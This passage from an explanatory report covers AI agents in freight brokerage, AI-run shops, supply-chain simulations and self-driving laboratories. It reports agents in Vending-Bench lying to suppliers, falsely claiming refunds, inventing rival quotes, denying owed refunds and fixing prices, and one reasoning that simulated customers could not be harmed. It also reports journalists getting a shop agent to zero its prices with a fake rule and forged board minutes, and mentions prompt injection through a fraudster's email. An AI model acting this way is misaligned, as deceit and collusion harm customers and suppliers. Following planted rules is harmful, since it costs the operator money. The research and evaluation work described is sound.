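The staffing figures are more reliable. C.H. Robinson had 11,388 employees on 30 June 2026, down 11% from 12,803 a year earlier. In its North American road business, the average number of employees fell by 11.6% while freight volume rose by about 1.5%, so each employee handled roughly 15% more freight. The company claims productivity has risen by over 60% since the end of 2022.

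It is unclear how much of this came from agents. The company has also been removing wasteful steps from its processes, and contractors may have taken over some of the work. An earlier fall in staff is even harder to interpret. The trade news site Trucking Dive reports that average headcount dropped from just over 14,500 to just under 13,000 in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and links the drop to automation, but C.H. Robinson also sold its European road business that year.

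In its July 2026 strategy summary, C.H. Robinson (2026) quotes Arun Rajan, its chief strategy and innovation officer, as saying, "This is not about automating tasks or taking people out of the process." That is hard to reconcile with the results published the same day, in which Bozeman credits the strategy with automating manual work and the accounts include $8 million in severance and other personnel costs from workforce reductions. Total personnel spending still rose 0.9%, mainly because of higher incentive pay.

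C.H. Robinson is now extending agents to international freight, where they cut quoting times from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026). The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth* (2026) mentions AI-driven productivity alongside a 28.5% rise in gross profit per tonne of air freight in the third quarter, but market prices strongly affect that measure, so the profit growth doesn't show how well the agents work.

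Comparable figures from other brokers are scarce, and there may soon be one fewer large rival to compare. Fisher (2026), in *C.H. Robinson’s $5.8B RXO acquisition aims to lead freight consolidation*, reports a deal that would combine two of the biggest brokers that own few trucks. If RXO's freight moves onto C.H. Robinson's AI agents, a fault in one of them will affect more shipments.

### When a wrong booking spreads

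Suppose a Mexican exporter emails in early June to request a pickup on "6/7", meaning 6 July, and an agent reads it the American way, as 7 June. Within minutes, other agents could find a truck and reserve a loading slot. The truck arrives, the goods aren't ready and the carrier charges for the wasted trip. The driver may miss the next load and disrupt another customer's schedule, and a shop waiting for the goods might order more from another supplier.

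Checking the records against each other would not reveal the mistake, because the dates in the booking and the appointment both came from the same wrong order. A second model that rereads the email might well produce the same wrong date. Asking the exporter to confirm "Sunday 7 June" would probably catch the mistake, though it would add a short delay.

A single mistake in the settings employees enter can affect many loads. If someone enters the wrong opening hours for a warehouse, the appointment agent may use them for every load that goes there.

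C.H. Robinson handles about 100,000 shipments a day, so a hypothetical error rate of one order in 1,000 would mean 100 bad orders daily. Human clerks also make mistakes, such as misreading dates. Judging whether agents make more or fewer would require both error rates, and neither seems to be public. The company's accounts show that claims expenses in its North American road business rose in the second quarter of 2026. Agent errors could have contributed, but the company gave no cause, and damage, theft or road accidents could also explain the rise.

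### False carriers

Thieves can steal a load without breaking into a truck by persuading a broker to hand it to them. CargoNet, a service of the data company Verisk, records cargo theft and related crimes in the United States and Canada. The figures below come from Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026), *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) and *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026).

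| Period | Incidents | Change in a year | Estimated losses | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 3,594 | Almost none | Nearly $725 million | +60% |
| January–March 2026 | 767 | −5% | $132 million | Almost none |
| April–June 2026 | 677 | −26% | $305 million | +124% |

Incidents fell again to 547 in July to September 2026, 33% fewer than a year earlier, according to Verisk's November update (2026). Thieves are stealing less often but taking more valuable goods. FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet releases Q2 cargo theft report to highlight rising financial losses* (2026) lists metals and business technology as the main targets.

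Verisk (2026) explains in its September analysis that false carriers are hard to spot because criminals may take over a real carrier's email, phone system or account on a platform that brokers use for checks. This gives them the right contact details and lets them see which loads are moving. They can also wait until an honest carrier has collected the goods and then change the delivery address, which a broker who runs checks only when choosing the carrier will not catch.

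If a fraudster impersonates a licensed carrier, both an agent and a person checking the licence would find a valid one. A person might notice that a familiar dispatcher sounds odd, but an agent could compare every change of address with the carrier's past behaviour, which a busy clerk is unlikely to do. Agents also add a weakness, because the fraudster's email could contain a prompt injection.

None of these crimes requires AI. Verisk also helped with a Manhattan case against a ring accused of posing as legitimate carriers, which Verisk (2026) describes as part of a growing trend of impersonation. Language models could make this fraud easier by writing fluent emails and placing many calls at once. Carriers used to automated calls from brokers may also find it harder to recognise an automated call from a thief asking where a load is. These fears are reasonable, but there appears to be no public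 count of cargo thefts in which criminals used AI, or in which they deceived a broker's AI agent rather than an employee. The falling number of incidents does not suggest a surge in automated theft, though it would also be consistent with thieves using better tools to pick fewer, more valuable loads.

### Identity checks and spending limits

C.H. Robinson requires its American and Canadian carriers to sign a contract. It checks US carriers' licences, insurance and federal authority to operate, at signing and afterwards through an outside service. These checks should keep out unqualified companies, but they can't show that the person sending the emails works for the carrier. To confirm that, a broker needs a way to contact the carrier that a thief doesn't control, or someone at the warehouse to compare the truck and driver with the booking. The broker also needs to check separately any change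 to the delivery address after pickup.

Spending limits help less here than with shopping agents. C.H. Robinson offers carriers up to 60% of their fee in advance at pickup, so on the $2,000 load above, a false carrier might collect about $1,000. The average theft in 2025 was worth $273,990. Most of the potential loss is the freight itself, so a broker should also limit the value of the goods an agent can release to a carrier without a person's approval.

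Even very rare thefts can cancel the benefit of automation. If an agent saves $5 on each booking (an invented figure), one additional theft of average size in every 55,000 bookings would offset the entire saving. Part of the loss may fall on insurers or the carrier.

There is little evidence about which safeguards work. The fall in incidents doesn't show that identity checks work, because Verisk pointed to reduced activity by domestic criminal groups, particularly in Texas and the Southeast, as a reason for the decline in the first quarter of 2026. Brokers could learn more by adding an extra check to some loads and comparing their losses with those on similar loads without it, but none seems to have published such a test.

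## Ordering stock: an AI-run shop and simulated supply chains

Freight brokers publish little about their agents' mistakes, but Anthropic has published many that an agent made while running a small shop in its San Francisco office. Researchers have also had agents run simulated supply chains, where one firm's order becomes the next firm's demand, so a small misjudgment can grow.

### The first shop

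In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

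The agent, which staff named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered messages on Slack from its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and write emails. The agent was not told that its emails reached only Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler. Andon Labs' employees also restocked the fridge and did other physical work for an hourly fee.

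The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, and it refused requests for harmful ones. Its pricing was poor. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which led to more requests for metal cubes. The agent quoted prices without researching the cost and sold cubes for less than it had paid.

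Customers also talked the agent into discounts and free goods. One asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off even though they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

For a time, the agent told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up. It also described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and later promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this behavior.

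The shop lost money, and the steepest loss came from the metal cubes. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made the agent too willing to grant requests. A model trained to please the person it is talking to will tend to favour a customer who wants a discount over the owner who pays for it, because the owner usually isn't in the conversation.

### Better tools and an AI boss

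Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It could collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so every purchase needed a person.

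The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, which staff named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to keep the first one disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so Cash had many of the same weaknesses as the agent it was supervising.

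The agents also continued to overlook the law. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

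### What the journalists achieved

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the system. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) reports that the agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. According to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), the Journal's director of data journalism cited a fake company rule and demanded that the agent stop charging for goods. The agent cut every price to zero. Another reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended Cash's authority to approve decisions.

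The Journal's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars, but Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, says the agent was more than $1,000 in the red after three weeks.

These tricks resemble prompt injection, but a shop agent can't avoid them by ignoring outsiders, because it has to read customers' messages and often do what they ask. A checkout that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the zero prices, whatever rules or documents the agent accepted.

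### From a fridge to a boutique

Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by the time it published its *Safety Report August 2025*. In April 2026, it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that sells games, tote bags and household items. The company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

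Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). This protects them if Luna makes a mistake about wages, as the earlier agent did.

In its first weeks, Luna made errors in staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. These included candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

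### Lies and price-fixing in Vending-Bench

A real shop takes many months to produce one result. Andon Labs can repeat the exercise much faster in a simulation called Vending-Bench. Each task in the original *Vending-Bench* (2025) was simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long runs. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and adds complications such as suppliers who try to exploit the agent, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

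In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. It made some of that money through deceit. The agent falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. It also told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, while it was buying from competitors. The supplier cut its prices by 40%, according to Claude World.

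In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location, and Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into fixing prices. These agents reached explicit agreements, unlike the trading programs described earlier, which earned cartel-like profits without communicating.

| Model | Results published | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
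| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without those tactics |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, but performed worse |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Invented a rival quote and was the only model to start price-fixing against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Invented rival bids and ignored complaints that called for refunds |

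The April comparison comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who cited Andon Labs but had an obvious interest in the result. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays the post. The next two rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the conduct in the last row.

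Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic. TechFeed reports that when three models competed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts are an odd measure of harm, because a seller that breaks a minimum-price agreement misleads the other sellers but lets customers pay less. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed such an agreement and soon sold below the minimum, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5's move into wholesaling is more worrying for customers, because it offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

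It is hard to tell how these agents would behave in a real business. The test's instructions told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, which an agent might reasonably read as permission to use ruthless tactics. Agents may also recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed, according to AI Engineer (2026). Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 5 behaved deceptively less often than its other recent models, so behaviour evidently depends on the setting. But a company can't rely on an agent to distinguish a simulation from the real world. In several of the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, agents attacked real systems after developers had told them they were in a simulation.

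### How a small rise in demand grows

A shop that orders too many candles mostly harms itself, unless its supplier takes the order as a sign of rising demand and orders too many as well. The beer game, a management exercise from the 1960s, shows how far such a mistake can spread up a supply chain.

Four players each run one firm in a supply chain: a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor or a factory. Their only decision each week is how much to order from the next firm up the chain or, for the factory, how much to brew. Only the shop sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk. Orders and deliveries take time. Every crate in stock costs money, and every crate a firm owes its customer costs more, often twice as much. The players all try to keep the whole chain's costs low.

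The problem appears even in a simplified version without delays. Suppose customers have been buying four crates a week and start buying five. Each firm wants to finish the week with as much stock as it has just sold. The shop begins with four crates, sells five and wants five left over, so it orders six. The wholesaler receives the order for six, assumes orders will stay at that level and orders eight.

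| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One extra crate at the shop makes the factory brew 16 extra crates and then stop for two weeks. If each firm keeps $c$ weeks of sales in stock, a rise of $d$ crates becomes a rise of

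$$d\,(1+c)^n$$

after $n$ firms. Here $d$ and $c$ are both 1 and there are four firms, which gives 16. With two weeks of stock, the factory would brew 81 extra crates. Economists call this growth the bullwhip effect, because a small flick of the handle makes the end of the whip swing widely.

Delays make the swings worse because players tend to forget what they have already ordered. A wholesaler that is ten crates short might order ten each week until the first delivery arrives. If delivery takes three weeks, it ends up with 20 crates too many.

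### Agents against students

In the main recent study, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had language models play all four roles. Customers bought four units a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. They repeated each 25-week game 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. The paper cites earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well as students.

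Older models without step-by-step reasoning ran up roughly twice the costs of the student teams. Among newer models, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% relative to the students, and Qwen-3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, cut them by 77%. With help such as spending limits and shared information, three models cut costs by 50–80%.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Typical variation, as a share of the average |
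|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with special training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Every game had the same customers, rules and prompts, so the variation came from the models. The shop's orders varied little between games, but the variation grew towards the factory and over time. It remained even when customers bought exactly four units every week.

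Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues argue that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, so the extra answers repeated the same errors. A spending cap helped because it stopped agents that had run out of stock from placing enormous orders. It reduced Qwen's typical variation from 26% to 12%. Its effect on Qwen's average cost is uncertain, since the paper reports a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another.

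The special training in the last row used reinforcement learning on invented demand patterns and pooled the experience of all four firms in one model. This worked best, but rival companies might not agree to share the necessary data.

Students are also a fairly weak comparison. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) compared newer models with a simple formula that orders enough each day to bring a firm's stock, plus the goods on their way and minus unfilled orders, back to a fixed target. In normal weather, costs were higher than the formula's by 4% with GPT-6.1 Terra, 16% with GPT-6.2 Sol, 44% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 77% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. All four models still had lower costs than a second formula that imitates how people order.

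The first formula had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its targets to this pattern of demand. But a firm that knows its demand reasonably well can do the same in a spreadsheet, which gives the same answer every time.

Results from small experiments can be misleading when agents vary this much. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, ran a similar chain with three small models for 12 periods. With all three models, orders swung more than customers' purchases did, and the swings mostly grew towards the top of the chain. Amar then repeated some games with identical settings, and the size of the swings at one firm varied by a factor of up to 17. In the first round, the software had also recorded failed calls to the model as orders for zero units. A real company could make the same mistake if its ordering system treated a crashed agent as one that had chosen not to buy.

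Amar searched the experiment by keyword for side deals involving money and found that no agent had proposed one, though the search could have missed some. The rules banned such deals, and agents were told that the game recorded violations. The firms also bought from and sold to each other instead of competing. These differences may explain the contrast with Vending-Bench.

### More information is not always better

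If the wholesaler in the example had known that customers were buying only one extra crate, it would have had little reason to order eight. Long and colleagues tested this by telling every agent what customers bought each week. Costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Qwen-3 4B.

Five weeks of purchase history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped the older GPT-4o mini considerably, but the stronger models did worse with these than with the latest figure alone. Information about other firms' stock helped little and often made the swings larger.

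People seem to respond differently to shared information. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) revisits a classic experiment in which sharing stock levels reduced the swings between human players without removing them. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that sharing information openly improved coordination between language-model agents too. The harm that Long and colleagues observed may therefore depend on the model or on how the prompt presents the data.

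Joo and colleagues' typhoon experiment shows how accurate information can raise costs. A port supplies the importer, which supplies a wholesaler and then a shop. A first warning gives a 50% chance that the port will close for three days, and an update raises this to 70% or lowers it to 30%. The port normally handles four units a day, so a closure holds up 12 and the expected shortage is

$$0.5 \times 3 \times 4 = 6 \text{ units}.$$

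For the formula, the best response was for the importer alone to add about half that amount, which saved a little money on average. Most agents ordered far more. When the update pointed towards a closure, Opus 5.5's chain ordered 3.3 times as much extra stock as a chain whose importer prepared for the full expected shortage. In the Sol, Opus and Sonnet chains, the shop and wholesaler also stocked up, although neither gets its goods directly from the port.

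On average, the warnings raised costs for all four models. The increases of 17 units for Terra and 26 for Sol could be chance. The increase was 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet, whose costs rose on all ten demand patterns tested. For comparison, the formula's total cost in normal weather was 593. Even when the port did close, the warnings didn't save any model money on average.

Part of the problem is that all four firms read the same warning and prepare for the same shortage. When the researchers made every firm add the full expected shortage to its target, even the formula's costs rose by about 63. The shop and the wholesaler drew down the importer's stock before the port closed, leaving the importer with less just as it was about to lose its supply. This resembles the trading experiments in which agents all reacted to the same piece of commentary, except that here the information was true.

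### Profit and conduct

Profit is a convenient measure of a shop agent's performance because it is a single number that needs no interpretation, and it exposes real faults such as selling tungsten below cost. But a dollar saved by denying a refund counts as much as a dollar earned from a well-chosen product. In its review of the simulated year, Opus 4.6 listed refund avoidance among its successes because it had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year".

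A real shop would later lose some of that money. Suppose 200 customers a year are entitled to a refund of $3.50 (the figures are invented). Refusing them all saves $700. If one in ten then stops coming, and each would have brought in $60 of profit over the following year, the shop loses $1,200. Accounts that stop at the end of the first year show most of the gain and little of the loss.

Dishonest agents do not always earn more, even within a year. By Altman's account, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while treating suppliers and customers honestly. This is encouraging, but it also means that readers can't tell from a ranking by profit which agents lied.

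Average profit is also a poor measure of how consistently an agent performs. GPT-5 mini ran up lower costs than the students on average, but its worst game cost more than twice its own average. A company with one supply chain has to bear whichever result it gets. If it switched to the agent after a few good months, it might have seen only the better results.

A firm's profit also excludes the costs it imposes on other firms. A shop can keep its stock low by sending erratic orders and leaving the wholesaler to hold reserve stock. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the supply chain did worse than with no training. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* likewise found that self-interested agents made the chain perform worse.

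*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It describes other tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions. A shop owner could do some of this tracing with ordinary records, by comparing the refunds an agent promised with those it paid, and what it told suppliers with what it actually ordered.

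## Laboratories in which AI chooses the experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots do much of the physical work, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. In a project published in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed tens of thousands of experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and reached a cost 40% below a published benchmark. People still prepared the materials, wrote the robots' instructions and fixed the process when measurements were too noisy.

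### Making protein without living cells

Laboratories usually make a protein by putting DNA into living cells and waiting for the cells to build it. In cell-free protein synthesis, scientists break the cells open and mix their internal machinery with DNA that encodes the protein, energy and raw materials. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that this method lets researchers test many proteins quickly, but that the mixture is expensive and has so many interacting ingredients that it is hard to improve by intuition.

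GPT-5's goal was to minimise the cost of ingredients per gram of protein. The team used a standard test protein that glows green, so a brighter sample contains more of it. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a cycle with five stages:

1. **Design.** GPT-5 proposes mixtures for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. Each plate tests 78 mixtures four times each. The other wells hold known amounts of the protein and other controls.
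2. **Validity check.** Ordinary software rejects any design that needs unavailable ingredients, volumes the robots can't dispense or a layout without the right controls.
3. **Robotic run.** Ginkgo's software turns the design into instructions for the robots, which fill the wells and move the plate between machines.
4. **Measurement.** An instrument reads the glow, and software uses the wells with known amounts to convert brightness into grams of protein.
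5. **Redesign.** GPT-5 analyses the results, writes a notebook entry with its interpretation and designs the next batch.

The project went through six rounds in six months.

| Round | Plates | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started without any experimental data | Starting point |
| 2 | 32 | Results from round 1 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 3 | 64 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
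| 4 | 48 | Internet access, a computer, a rival group's paper, fuller data, and better DNA and cell extract | Large improvement in both |
| 5 | 62 | Nothing major | Further improvement in both |
| 6 | 128 | Experts' written criteria for choosing among designs | Similar cost per litre, higher yield |

Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures in these rounds, and more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in the whole project. OpenAI's summary uses the larger figures.

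The biggest improvement came in round 4, when the team gave GPT-5 new tools and a rival group's paper, and also used better materials. The results therefore can't show how much each change contributed. GPT-5 had already suggested several of the ingredients the rival group relied on before it saw the paper, so not all of its good ideas came from there.

The team also did not test a conventional optimisation program on the same problem, although such programs can be efficient. *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* describes a statistical method that found good conditions for several enzyme reactions in few experiments. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025) had also automated the search for better cell-free mixtures, using a statistical method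 to choose the experiments and ChatGPT-4 to write code.

GPT-5 rarely made a serious error that reached the robots. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one, a unit conversion error left out most of the ingredients, and the wells produced no protein. But the team had asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed the validity check. The low error rate therefore reflects the combined performance of GPT-5 and the check.

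### What the 40% compares

The ingredients for the cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein. The benchmark was $698, which Smith and colleagues calculated from the rival group's August 2025 paper. Yield also rose 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. The team used the rival group's ingredient prices where it could, so cheaper suppliers are unlikely to explain the saving. But it took the benchmark's yield from the published paper, so some of the difference could come from how the two laboratories prepared their materials.

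Picking the best of thousands of noisy results can exaggerate an improvement. The team reduced this problem by retesting the leading mixtures. All six mixtures it published cost $470 or less per gram.

GPT-5's choice of ingredients may explain only part of the saving. By the paper's figures, a litre of the new mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the benchmark. Most of that difference came from the cell extract and the DNA, which the team's standard reaction contained in fixed amounts, smaller than the rival group's. GPT-5's choices may have kept the yield high despite the smaller amounts, but the paper doesn't separate the two effects. The cost per gram also excludes the robots, plates and staff.

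The $422 result came from small tubes that staff tested by hand. The same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein in a 384-well plate, where oxygen probably reaches it less easily. Its plate yield was the lowest of the six published mixtures. GPT-5 received most of its feedback from these plates, which are an imperfect guide to performance in tubes. A laboratory that uses plates would do better with another of the six, which cost $430 per gram in tubes and had nearly three times the benchmark's estimated yield in plates, although its plate results varied widely.

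The team also tried one of the mixtures on 12 other proteins. A standard test showed six of them clearly, and a second test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the improvement may not carry over to other proteins or other cell-free systems. It also acknowledges that the model's ability to improve laboratory methods may matter for biosecurity. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work.

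### The A-Lab and its disputed discoveries

In 2023, software at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had to recognise materials that, as far as its developers knew, had mostly never been made. This is harder than measuring the glow of a known protein. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, gave the lab 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. The lab used several specialised models instead of one general language model with tools.

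Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software estimated which compounds were present, then checked its answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counted the attempt as a success. Otherwise, another program used the result to choose a new recipe.

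The A-Lab tested 355 recipes in 17 days, and its team reported making 41 of the 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated refinement was unreliable and had misidentified most of the products.

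They also argued that the predictions did not account for disorder. In a crystal that contains both sodium and potassium, for example, the two elements may occupy separate, regular positions or share the same positions at random. The calculations assumed regular positions, but Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar diffraction patterns, so software that checks only for the ordered version may report a good match for the wrong material.

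Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data supporting the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues formally corrected their paper in 2026. In *Author Correction*, they reported that they had reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and that outside reviewers had assessed the work.

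| | Original paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 36 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Meaning of "novel" | Readers took it to mean new to science | New to the prediction platform, but not necessarily to science |

The team removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake, and four more because diffraction alone could not show whether they were present. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, gives the corrected target count and recommends that studies state whether they report a design, a material someone has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

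The correction supports the software's identifications much more than the critics did, but it withdraws the claim that made the paper famous. The same difficulties have continued elsewhere. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a later project that made seven of 16 targets chosen from a database, but researchers had apparently reported six of those seven before.

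### When a wrong measurement ends the search

The A-Lab used its measurements to decide when to stop trying to make a target material. If its software missed a success, the laboratory would try another recipe and might recognise the material the next time, but if the software wrongly identified a success, the search for that target ended. False successes were therefore more likely than missed ones to go uncorrected.

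Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a target is impossible to make, but the software wrongly reports success after 10% of attempts (an invented rate). The A-Lab tested about six recipes per target on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in six attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47.$$

A measurement that is wrong one time in ten would then produce a false discovery for almost half of such targets. A laboratory can avoid many of these false discoveries by confirming each apparent success with a different kind of measurement.

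Looking for ways a result could be wrong also helps. Leeman and colleagues criticise looking only for evidence of a new material without checking whether known compounds could explain the pattern. The cell-free project had a big advantage in checking its results, because every plate included known amounts of the protein. The A-Lab had no real sample of most targets to compare with, so its software had to use patterns calculated from theory.

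A better fit score would not entirely solve the problem. Shin, Bridges and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee explain in *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) that the usual score for Rietveld refinement can favour a wrong answer or penalise a correct one, especially when the data are noisy or the sample contains impurities. Experts therefore also look at the plotted pattern. The team built an agent that inspects the plots too, and had a second language model grade its work against criteria written by a scientist. The agent produced a credible fit even for the most detailed scan, but it still broke the rules on how it was supposed to proceed.

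### Language models join the A-Lab

Ceder's group has since built a second version of the A-Lab inside a sealed chamber filled with nitrogen, for materials that air would spoil. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for solid materials that conduct lithium well enough for future batteries. They ran GPT-5 as agents with different roles. One agent looked for surprising results and proposed experiments to explain them, and another looked for patterns and applied them to new combinations of metals.

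The laboratory made 352 samples in 53 days at the end of 2025. The agents designed 263 of them and people designed the rest. A sample counted as successful if it conducted lithium well enough and was mostly the intended type of crystal. The success rate rose from 1.33% in the agents' first 75 samples to 5.33% in their last 75.

This fourfold rise is from one success in the first group to four in the last. If five successes were split at random between two groups of 75, the later group would get at least four of them about 18% of the time. The agents may have improved, but the numbers are too small to be sure. People designed 77 samples at the start and none succeeded, but those included random mixtures and samples meant to test the equipment, so they are not a fair measure of human skill.

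The agents also proposed explanations that the laboratory could not test. They often attributed differences in conductivity to the arrangement of the metal atoms, which the available instruments could not measure directly. Fei and colleagues recommend adding more kinds of measurement, and having agents estimate their uncertainty and defer to people when it is high.

### Public money and shared laboratories

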